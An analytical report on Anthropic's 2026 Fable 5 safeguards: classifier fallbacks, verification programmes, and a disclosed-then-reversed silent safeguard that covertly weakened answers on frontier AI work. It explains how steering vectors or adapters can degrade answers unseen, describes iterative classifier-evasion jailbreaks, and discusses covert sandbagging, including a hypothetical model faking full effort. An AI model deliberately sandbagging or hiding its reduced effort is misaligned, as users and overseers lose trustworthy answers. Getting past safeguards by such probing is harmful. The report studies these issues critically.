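Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision not to wait for a more precise classifier, on the grounds that waiting would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted internal and outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm). The update reached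 Anthropic's own services on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock and other cloud platforms to follow, so for a while the same question could trigger a fallback on one platform but not on another.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, help students and give clinicians more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

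If the 85% reduction applies to all biology fallbacks, most of what the first filter blocked was material Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer once a better classifier was in place. But *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes a narrower reduction, in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In either case, virologists may have noticed little improvement.

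A provider can make its safety classifiers stricter after a model's release. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Before restoring access on July 1, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could therefore have found Fable 5 less useful in July than in June even if its weights had not changed.

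False positives can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to blocks related to biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, which implies that its false positive rate was higher for them.

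### Access for vetted users

Better classifiers can solve only part of the problem, because the text of a request often does not show whether it is dangerous. Scientists who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Checking who is asking can help. OpenAI does this for defenders through Daybreak Blue, and Anthropic has two programmes of its own.

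Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces the cybersecurity filters for people doing defensive work. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, does something similar for professional research in biology. Each program relaxes only the filters that its members need. For example, a biologist using Mythos 5.1 through the life sciences program gets more permissive biology safeguards but still has the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

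Access has widened slowly. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. By August, when it announced discounted plans for scientists, it had enrolled the first participants, but other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organisations. The life sciences programme verifies organisations, so a student or independent researcher who does not belong to one may be unable to get access.

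Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations through the verification programmes. Security teams can now also apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities on Opus 5.5, which the cyber programme previously left out, and on Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

An account can also matter in ways other than verification. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" among the company's methods for reducing false positives, but does not specify them.

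### Filters on the newest models

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. The figure reflects both this more permissive policy and a more accurate classifier, and Anthropic does not say how much each contributed.

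Fable 5.2, released in November, has filters in the same fields. Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research. Some of the same restrictions have also spread to Opus, the tier below:

| Subject | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits and other offensive security work | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
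| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback |

Anthropic attributes the difference in biology filters to capability. It considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out long research projects that could lead to significant risk, but considers Opus 5.5 capable enough to need filters like Fable's. A virologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore find that the filters block many questions Opus 5 would answer, and would need verification to benefit from any improvements in their field.

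## The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In its launch post for Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it would discuss each of the model's new safeguards in turn. It described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. For fallbacks in these areas, it promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." It referred readers to the system card for its wider set of safeguards.

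Section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page document published the same day, described a fourth area. If someone asked Fable 5 for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced ones, Anthropic would make the model less effective. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Someone who had read only the launch post could reasonably have expected a notice whenever a new safeguard affected an answer.

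Anthropic rewrote section 1.5 two days later, but several people had already copied the original wording, including Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Scope and stated reason

Anthropic gave three examples of work that the safeguard covered: building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. It said the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

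If "traffic" means requests, which Anthropic did not specify, that is about 300 requests in a million. But some customers could have met the safeguard often. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have acted on 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, it would have acted on 1% of their requests.

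Anthropic also made the estimate before the public had used the model, so it was a forecast. thezvi noted that many people on X were confident the true rate was much higher. They had no way to check, because affected answers carried no label.

Anthropic said it added the safeguard because Fable 5 could speed up other AI developers. In a February 2026 risk report, it had worried about helping them build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical restriction would also work against the people most willing to break those terms. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. Critics suspected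 that it also wanted to protect its commercial lead.

### How each method could weaken one kind of answer

Anthropic named three methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It introduced them with "methods such as", so it may have used one of them, a combination, or something similar. It did not explain how it applied them, but the general techniques are public, and each can be made fairly selective.

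A provider can limit the side effects by using a classifier to apply the intervention only to restricted requests. It can also design the intervention to have little effect on other work, so that a harmless request flagged by mistake is still answered almost as well. Anthropic seems to have wanted both. It promised to improve the precision of its "detection methods", and it expected the interventions to have minimal effect on the model's behaviour apart from limiting its usefulness for frontier development.

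Suppose an engineer finds that a training run on 1,024 chips is barely faster than one on 512, and asks Fable 5 why. To answer well, Fable 5 might use the engineer's logs to work out that the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another, then suggest a specific change to how they exchange data.

With prompt modification, the service changes the text the model receives. It could add an instruction to give only general advice, or remove the logs from the request. The model might then suggest checking the network and the batch size, which is sensible but not much help. The drawback for the provider is that the model may ignore an added instruction or mention it in the answer.

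A provider can add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behavior without any visible instruction. To find one, the provider could record the activations while the model writes expert answers about training infrastructure, record them again while it writes superficial ones, and average each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly corresponds to expertise in the subject. Subtracting this direction from the model's activations should make its answers more superficial.

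Adding a fixed vector shifts all activations by the same amount, so this method needs a classifier to avoid affecting other requests. A related method removes only the part of the activations that lies along the direction. In the earlier example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activations of (3, 1, 2) scored 2.6 along it. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), which scores zero. Activations of (4, −3, 2) already score zero, so the method does not change them. If ordinary coding produced activations like these, it would be unaffected even with the safeguard on, but real activations rarely separate so cleanly.

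With parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the provider could train an adapter on restricted questions paired with mediocre answers and other questions paired with the model's normal answers. This would push the adapter to change the model's behaviour only on the restricted subject. The adapter in the earlier example added the two input numbers and made an adjustment in proportion to the sum, which turned (1, 2) into (2.5, 0.5). For the input (2, −2), the sum is zero, so the output is still (2, −2). A real adapter could similarly have a large effect on some inputs and almost none on others.

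Anthropic never published which methods the safeguard used, what exactly triggered them, or how often they affected the wrong requests. It said only that Claude would "still respond helpfully", not how much worse the answers became or whether they were just vaguer or contained errors. An engineer might lose an afternoon to a vague answer but weeks of computing time to a plausible wrong one. Without test scores with the safeguard on and off, nobody outside the company can estimate how much it reduces the model's capability, although they can for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters.

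### Reasoning failures in the prototypes

The best available evidence of how the weakening could affect the model is in the system card's discussion of model welfare. Anthropic (2026, section 7.6) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, which led to "apparent distress". It compares the behaviour to the "answer thrashing" it had documented in Claude Mythos Preview, where a model goes back and forth between answers.

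Anthropic then tracked apparent distress using external markers and probes of the model's activations. It found that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than with no safeguard.

Anthropic wanted to limit Claude Fable 5's effectiveness in one field, and its early attempts disrupted the model's reasoning badly enough to cause repeated failures. These failures matter for capability whether or not a language model can be distressed, which is disputed. The published comparison for the launched version covers only distress, so it does not show whether the reasoning failures had stopped as well.

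In the section, Anthropic also describes the initial safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That wording fits a steering vector or an adapter better than an added instruction, though the safeguard may have combined these methods.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic says the central ones had been resolved by launch but does not say what they were. It adds that Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that later replaced the safeguard, though the model still expressed some concerns.

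### How the safeguard came to light

Anthropic disclosed the weakening in the system card on launch day, and a Hacker News reader quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the card on the forum. Some news reports nevertheless give the impression that researchers caught the weakening by using the model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that researchers "noted something odd" after the release, and wrongly states that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction.

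Others found it the same way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quoted the passage on launch day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) also traces the backlash to a paragraph in the card.

Engadget also wrote that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Fortune (2026) described the program as defaulting to a less capable one. These descriptions fit the later fallback better than the original safeguard, under which Fable 5 wrote the weakened answer itself. Checking a log of model names could reveal a reroute, but not an answer that Fable 5 had weakened itself.

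SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, is the main candidate for having detected the safeguard independently. Machine Heart's *Claude’s Secret ‘Dumb‑Down’ Triggers Research Community Backlash* reports the firm's unconfirmed claim that the policy had already hampered its research and programming work. The article describes no test, such as a comparison with another model or a repeat of the same requests after Anthropic removed the safeguard. SemiAnalysis works on subjects close to those the safeguard covered, so it may well have been affected. It could also have run into Fable 5's visible filters, which flagged many harmless requests in the first days, or have received some poor answers and blamed the policy after reading about it.

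Independent evaluators noticed the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long assignments. Fable 5 also flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The service logged the switch as a separate event, so the evaluators could compare the tasks Fable 5 completed alone with those in which Opus took part. The silent safeguard would not have given them such an event to look for.

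An ordinary benchmark would probably not have exposed the safeguard either. On FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 came first with an average of 2.12, compared with 3.26 for Opus 4.8 (lower is better). Some involve machine-learning research, such as designing new optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. If the safeguard had weakened Fable 5 on one or two of these, the effect could easily have gone unnoticed in the average.

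The evidence indicates that people knew about the weakening only because Anthropic had disclosed it. No published test detected it, but it may still have had an effect that went unnoticed, since the safeguard was in place for only about two days and gave users nothing to look for. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that an AI researcher could not know whether the safeguard had affected a particular request.

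### The reversal

Open-source developers, AI safety researchers and former Anthropic employees began objecting within hours of the release. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model but asked why it did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in other fields. Within 48 hours, Anthropic announced that it would do so.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a statement to developers, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target requests more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. It said that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see this every time it happened.

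On June 11 Anthropic published a revised system card with a changelog. The new section 1.5 describes a classifier aimed at the same three examples of frontier development but omits the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic also removed a footnote it considered no longer relevant, about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard. It kept the account of the prototypes and labelled it a description of the initial version.

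Anthropic warned that the change would lead to more false positives. A visible safeguard is easier to work around, because someone who sees each fallback can keep rewording a request until it gets through. The classifier therefore has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic did not say how large an increase it expected. It asked users to report mistakes through the feedback command in Claude Code, the thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests.

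More AI researchers could therefore expect to lose access to Fable 5 for some questions, but they would know when it happened and could ask elsewhere. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, very soon after the new arrangement began, because of the US export controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### The restriction in Fable 5.2

The restriction still exists in its visible form in Fable 5.2, the latest version, though flagged requests now go to Opus 5.

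| | Fable 5 at launch, June 9 | Fable 5 after the revision of June 11 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5, with its effectiveness limited | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| What the user of the app sees | Nothing unusual | A notice | A notice |
| What a developer gets through the API by default | An answer that looks normal | A block with a reason | A block with a reason |

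Anthropic has extended its frontier development safeguard to Opus 5.5, but the safeguard is easy to overlook. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on November 9, 2026, describes Fable as a model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The summary in the Fable 5.1 system card gives the same two fields as examples, and the card's table of contents lists no section on frontier development safeguards. Someone who relied on these descriptions might conclude that Anthropic had dropped the restriction.

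The false positives that Anthropic expected in June may have become less of a problem. By September, frontier development was among its categories with the lowest false-positive rates, although the company did not publish the figures.

The only evidence that Anthropic no longer silently weakens answers is its own statements. If a similar safeguard were still running, users would find it as hard to notice now as they did in June.

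## Whether hiding a safeguard can be justified

Anthropic apologised for its silent safeguard but still maintained that hiding it had a real advantage. The company never set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from its statements and from commentators who tried to reconstruct its reasoning, the case for silence has four premises:

1. Some uses of a model are dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.
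2. A visible block tells an adversary which requests the safeguard caught. Anthropic made this point in its apology, and thezvi compares such a block to an oracle that anyone can consult about the classifier's limits.
3. A silently weakened answer gives no such signal. This premise comes from *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, which makes the best case it can for the policy before criticising it.
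4. A silent safeguard can therefore target requests more narrowly and disturb fewer harmless users. This was Anthropic's stated reason for choosing one.

thezvi accepts much of this reasoning. Judged only by the answers users would receive, thezvi writes, silence was the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements, but it was still a very bad move. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, is blunter: none of the possible reasons for withholding access justified hiding the restriction.

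### What an adversary learns

Automated attacks on safeguards often work by trial and error. In boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute, a program keeps changing a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it, until the prompt gets through. The method can find general-purpose attacks on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Programs like this need a clear result from each attempt. A notice that the safeguard has acted provides one, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to score.

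People probe visible safeguards. Transformer reported in the week of Fable 5's release that the Institute's researchers had jailbroken the model within a few hours. thezvi quotes a user who said Fable 5 would help with interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) if the prompt mentioned safety every six words and never included the word "improve". The user was probably joking, but rewording prompts to get past a safeguard is a real method.

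It is less clear whether hiding a safeguard would stop a well-funded adversary. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that China would need only a few hours to learn what weakened answers look like. The attacker would ask a few hundred versions of a question almost certain to trigger the safeguard, then disguise the question and treat any answer no better than the earlier ones as a refusal. Another commenter replied that someone who has never seen the full model's work has nothing to compare the answers with. The first commenter suggested using a problem with a measurable score, on which the attacker's own laboratory already knows that a better result is possible.

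The exchange also produced a case in which silence clearly helps. Suppose the full model gives a brilliant answer to a hard question 10% of the time and the weakened model never does. With a visible block, one attempt shows whether a disguise worked. With a silent safeguard, the attacker needs 29 mediocre answers in a row to conclude that a disguise failed, if they accept less than a 5% chance of rejecting one that works. Testing 1,000 disguises could then take nearly 29,000 requests instead of 1,000, and Anthropic might notice the extra traffic. Silence makes probing slower and riskier, but it does least against attackers with plenty of money and accounts, including some of the foreign adversaries that most concerned Anthropic.

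If the aim is to deprive adversaries of information, announcing the safeguard in the system card already compromised it, because adversaries then knew to look for weakened answers. Some commenters wondered why Anthropic had mentioned it at all, and one suggested that a leak would have hurt the company's reputation far more than an admission. That is a sensible reason to disclose the policy, but it has nothing to do with security. Security alone would favour disclosing nothing, so anyone who defends silence about individual answers on that ground has to explain why the policy itself should be disclosed.

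### Harmless users who never find out

In its argument, Anthropic counts how many requests a safeguard affects but doesn't consider how much it harms each affected user. Someone who gets a visible fallback by mistake can reword the question, try another model or complain, while someone who gets a silently weakened answer may act on it.

Complaints also help make classifiers more precise. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits them with much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier filters, and argues that silent safeguards remove both this information and much of the incentive to improve. This is slightly overstated, because a company can look for mistakes itself by reviewing a sample of flagged requests. Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, so Anthropic would have had records to review. But a reviewer often can't tell what a request was for,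 and a company has less reason to hurry when nobody is complaining.

Without a notice, a user might not realize that another model has taken over. After the reversal, Opus 4.8 took over while one commenter was checking suspect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and its work was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. The mistake did very little harm in that case, but without the notice the commenter could not have reported it.

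A company can also widen a silent safeguard without telling anyone. Users might notice that the model had become worse, but they would not know why. The terms of service that Fable 5's safeguard helped to enforce are broad enough to allow this. They ban competing products and give training any machine-learning model as an example, which is far broader than the three kinds of frontier work that Anthropic listed.

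Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* extends this worry beyond AI research. With the same methods, a company could make an honest model less honest about a sensitive subject, or change its answers only for supporters of one political party. Governments could press companies to do so, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought presents these as possibilities and does not claim that any company has done them.

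Forethought also sees a plausible conflict with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave (the classifier rules of the same name are separate). Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make its shortcomings clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means performing below its ability on purpose. A defender could reply that the constitution covers what the model chooses to do, and that here the company acted on the model from outside. If so, the constitution is a poor guide to what users will get. thezvi notes a similar tension in the system card, which lists a model undermining research at other AI developers as a risk that Anthropic monitors.

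thezvi also offers a partial defence. Every AI company, thezvi points out, already inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sexual or violent content. The comparison has some force. However, trained limits of this kind mostly apply to everyone, so an outsider can test for them, whereas a safeguard with a hidden trigger might affect one customer and never affect the tester.

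### When a bad answer might be deliberate

A poor answer should worry a user more the closer their work is to the restricted subject. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and every weakened answer is poor. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, it accounts for about one poor answer in 170. For an engineer with 10% of requests affected, it accounts for about seven in ten, but the engineer can't tell which figure applies.

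thezvi argues that this uncertainty did more damage than the safeguard itself. If users worry about 3% of their requests, thezvi writes, that is much worse than a visible fallback on 0.3% of them. In a million requests, this means 30,000 worries against 3,000 fallbacks, so silence is worse overall even if a worry is only about a tenth as costly as a fallback. The 3% is purely illustrative, but the conclusion seems plausible for people who work on machine learning.

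Some AI safety researchers avoided the model altogether. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the many friends its writer asked in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. This evidence comes from one person's friends on the first day, but their uncertainty is easy to understand, since training a model to be safer can look very much like training it to be more capable. The restriction may therefore have slowed work on better safeguards, although Anthropic had justified it by the risk that other developers lacked safeguards.

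Critics also feared that the secrecy would stop academics from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* added that Anthropic could now explain away any disappointing outside result by saying that a safeguard had intervened.

### The separate objection to restricting rivals

Making the block visible addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not the complaint that Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research while denying that use to everyone else. Many critics made both complaints, and the reversal satisfied some more than others.

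Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected mainly to the restriction itself and accused Anthropic of inconsistency. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his alternative for slowing AI's self-improvement. He said the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it, so that "by definition" the frontier would not advance. A longer extract on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) makes clear that Howard does not himself want to slow this research.

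Howard's rule would keep the frontier from advancing only until a rival used the model to build a better one. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Anthropic can justify treating itself differently from its rivals if its safeguards are good enough and theirs are not, but Anthropic itself makes that judgement.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, seems to have objected mostly to the secrecy. Goldman quotes him as warning that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". After the reversal, according to thezvi, Ball considered the remaining restrictions crude but basically necessary.

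Nathan Lambert's position is between these two. At launch, in Interconnects, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user "categorically misaligned AI". In a follow-up post, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he wrote that the silent manipulation had damaged trust more than a restriction would have. It was now easy to see whether Fable 5 was restricted by testing it on real work. Lambert still objected to the restriction, because science depends on many independent researchers judging one another's ideas and cannot advance inside one company. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

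*Open platforms beat power plays*, published by DeepLearning.AI, compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. thezvi, however, thinks a company can reasonably refuse to let rivals use its product to build competing models. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that terms like its own are standard in the industry. It also cited national security, saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that adversaries could use Claude to improve their own chips. That reason does not apply to an American university, but a classifier that reads only the text of a request may not be able to tell a university from an adversary.

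Some people also suspect an unstated motive, which is to build a large lead so that the company could later pause and spend more on safety. Transformer says Anthropic's real motive is impossible to settle, since a company sincerely worried about safety and one protecting its power might act the same way. The newsletter argues that the more important question is who should make such decisions. It has no ready answer, and notes that forcing a company to sell to its competitors would also have drawbacks.

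### Biology, cybersecurity and dangerous errors

Fable 5 had visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity from the first day. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this as a puzzle in a footnote, since if hidden safeguards are safer, one would expect Anthropic to have used them against the misuse it fears most. For example, when asked to find weaknesses in an online service, Fable 5 could pretend to try its best and report only very basic ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell this from an honest failure.

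Anthropic's hurry to release the model does not explain the difference, because Anthropic was also in a hurry with biology and still launched with a very broad visible classifier there.

A more likely explanation is that the restrictions guard against different dangers, although Anthropic has not confirmed this. A single good answer about a weapon could do serious harm, so a provider will want to block such requests outright, with a wide safety margin. Slowing a rival's training work only requires making the answers worse on average. An attacker can also test whether an exploit works, and so learn much of what a hidden safeguard would conceal. If this is right, hidden safeguards are best suited to restrictions that can tolerate some failures. But those restrictions address the least serious dangers, so the case for deceiving users is also weakest there.

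A stronger reason against hiding safeguards in these fields is that they can mislead harmless users. Suppose a hospital's security team asks Fable 5 to check the software in a drug pump, a request that looks much like an attacker's. If a hidden safeguard made the model miss a serious flaw, the team might conclude that the pump was safe and connect it to patients. A doctor who asks about an unfamiliar poison faces a similar risk if the answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. A refusal would frustrate the team and the doctor, but they would know to look elsewhere.

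Silently weakening a model is very hard to defend where relying on a bad answer could injure someone, even if the provider promises only to make answers shallower and never to introduce errors. An omission can be as dangerous as an error when the reader believes a list of risks is complete. People who use an older model also get shallower answers, but they know which model they are using. The reasoning failures in Anthropic's early prototypes suggest, too, that it is difficult to weaken a model without introducing errors.

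Hiding a safeguard is easier to justify in frontier AI development, because the usual harm from a bad answer is wasted time and computing power. But the boundary of that field is uncertain. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would affect people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

### Remedies

The main proposals differ in who would find out that a safeguard had acted.

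| Remedy | What an affected user learns | What an adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to every user | That the safeguard affected this answer | Which requests it catches |
| Notice to verified users only | The same, but only if verified | Little, unless it obtains a verified account |
| Independent audit of scope | How the safeguard performs overall, but nothing about this answer | Little about particular requests |
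| Refusal instead of weakening | That the model did not help | Which requests it catches |

The visible fallbacks and API refusals that Anthropic adopted in June let users go elsewhere, but they also produce more false positives. Users also can't mistake a refusal for the model's best work. Lambert argues that a company should not release a model if it can't build a good enough visible classifier in time.

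The idea of notifying only verified users comes from Fable 5 itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* recounts asking the model about the policy and quotes part of its reply. Fable 5 described a narrow, publicly disclosed version as defensible, but called for firm limits on its scope, independent audits, and ideally a way for verified legitimate users to see when the safeguard had been applied. The model had found articles about the dispute through a web search, so its reply may largely reflect what the critics had written.

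Notifying only verified users would keep most of the secrecy, although someone with a stolen account could use the notices to test which requests trigger the safeguard. But a provider that trusts someone enough to tell them about a restriction could often lift it for them. Lambert proposes a similar programme, which would check researchers' identities and give academics and nonprofit workers access without the safeguards. thezvi suggests approved lists or account bans as alternatives to silent weakening. A provider using any such scheme has to decide how to treat a legitimate researcher at a competing company, who would still be a competitor after passing an identity check.

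A provider that insists on hiding a safeguard could have it audited. With access to the logs, an auditor could check how many flagged requests actually concerned frontier development and whether the share of affected traffic had risen above Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. Publishing those figures would reveal a growing scope or a high error rate without telling adversaries which wordings had failed. The figures would not help an engineer decide whether to trust a particular answer.

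Forethought recommends that companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that change answers under certain conditions, and that they prominently disclose any they do use. Prominence matters because Fable 5's safeguard was disclosed, but only on page 13 of the system card. Forethought also wants companies to publish a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system, not just the model. Employees who saw a company break these commitments would then have clear grounds to speak out. Forethought admits that voluntary pledges offer rather weak protection and thinks outside verification should eventually follow.

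The Guardian's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) calls for public funding for open-source models and for open-source software around them that balances capability with safety. People who run such a model on their own computers don't need to worry that a provider is secretly weakening its answers. But a provider would also have no way to stop them from using it for dangerous work.

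## How much capability filters and fallbacks take away

Outsiders can rarely compare a model with its filters on and off, but Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 come close to allowing this because they share the same weights. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards and Fable 5 with the ones the public gets, including the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Any refusals trained into the weights affect both versions, so the difference in scores should come only from the extra safeguards and chance.

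Anthropic's summary of results gives scores for both versions on four tests (all in percent):

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairs to large software projects) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (an easier set of repairs) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0 |
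| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

On the first three tests, the filters lower scores by half a point or less. Fable 5 keeps nearly all of its lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, however, it loses 3.7 points of the unfiltered model's 5.3-point lead over Opus.

Four tests are a small sample, and they leave out the fields where the filters have the most effect. ProgramBench, for example, asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, without the source code. Anthropic reports 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, but no separate score for Fable 5, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the test's central task. Anthropic also reports only a Mythos 5 score, 94.1%, for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The four pairs of scores are therefore good evidence about everyday programming and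 computer use, but poor evidence about science or security.

They fit Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. If the filters rarely trigger in ordinary work, they can't reduce the model's capability there by much.

### What a mixture of two models should score

The cost of a fallback depends on how often it happens and how much worse the second model is. Let M be the unfiltered model's score on a test, O the fallback model's score, and f the share of tasks that fall back. If the flagged tasks are a random sample of the test, and the fallback model does as well on them as if it had started them itself, the blended score B is

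B = (1 − f) × M + f × O

and the loss is

M − B = f × (M − O).

A filter takes away little capability if it seldom fires or if the fallback model is nearly as good. On SWE-bench Pro, where M − O is 11.1 points, a loss of 0.3 points corresponds to fallbacks on about 2.7% of tasks. This estimate is rough because Anthropic reports Fable 5's score as a whole number. A true score of 79.5% would mean a loss of 0.8 points and fallbacks on about 7% of tasks.

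For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic published the missing number. Each model made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, about 93 of them, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the task. The formula predicts a loss of

0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) ≈ 1.1 points,

or a score of 86.9%. Fable 5 actually scored 84.3%. If each trial simply passes or fails, the formula predicts about five more failures than Mythos 5 had, and Fable 5 had about 16 more.

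### Why Terminal-Bench lost more than the formula predicts

The flagged tasks may not be a random sample. If the filters had no effect on the other trials, the whole loss comes from the 93 flagged ones, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points lower on them than Mythos 5 would have. Since the overall gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is 5.3 points, the two models would then differ by only about 2 points on the other trials.

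That split is plausible because a cybersecurity classifier flags tasks that resemble attacks, and the two models differ most on that kind of work. They were almost 80 points apart on the Firefox exploit test, and the split would require only a much smaller gap on the flagged Terminal-Bench tasks.

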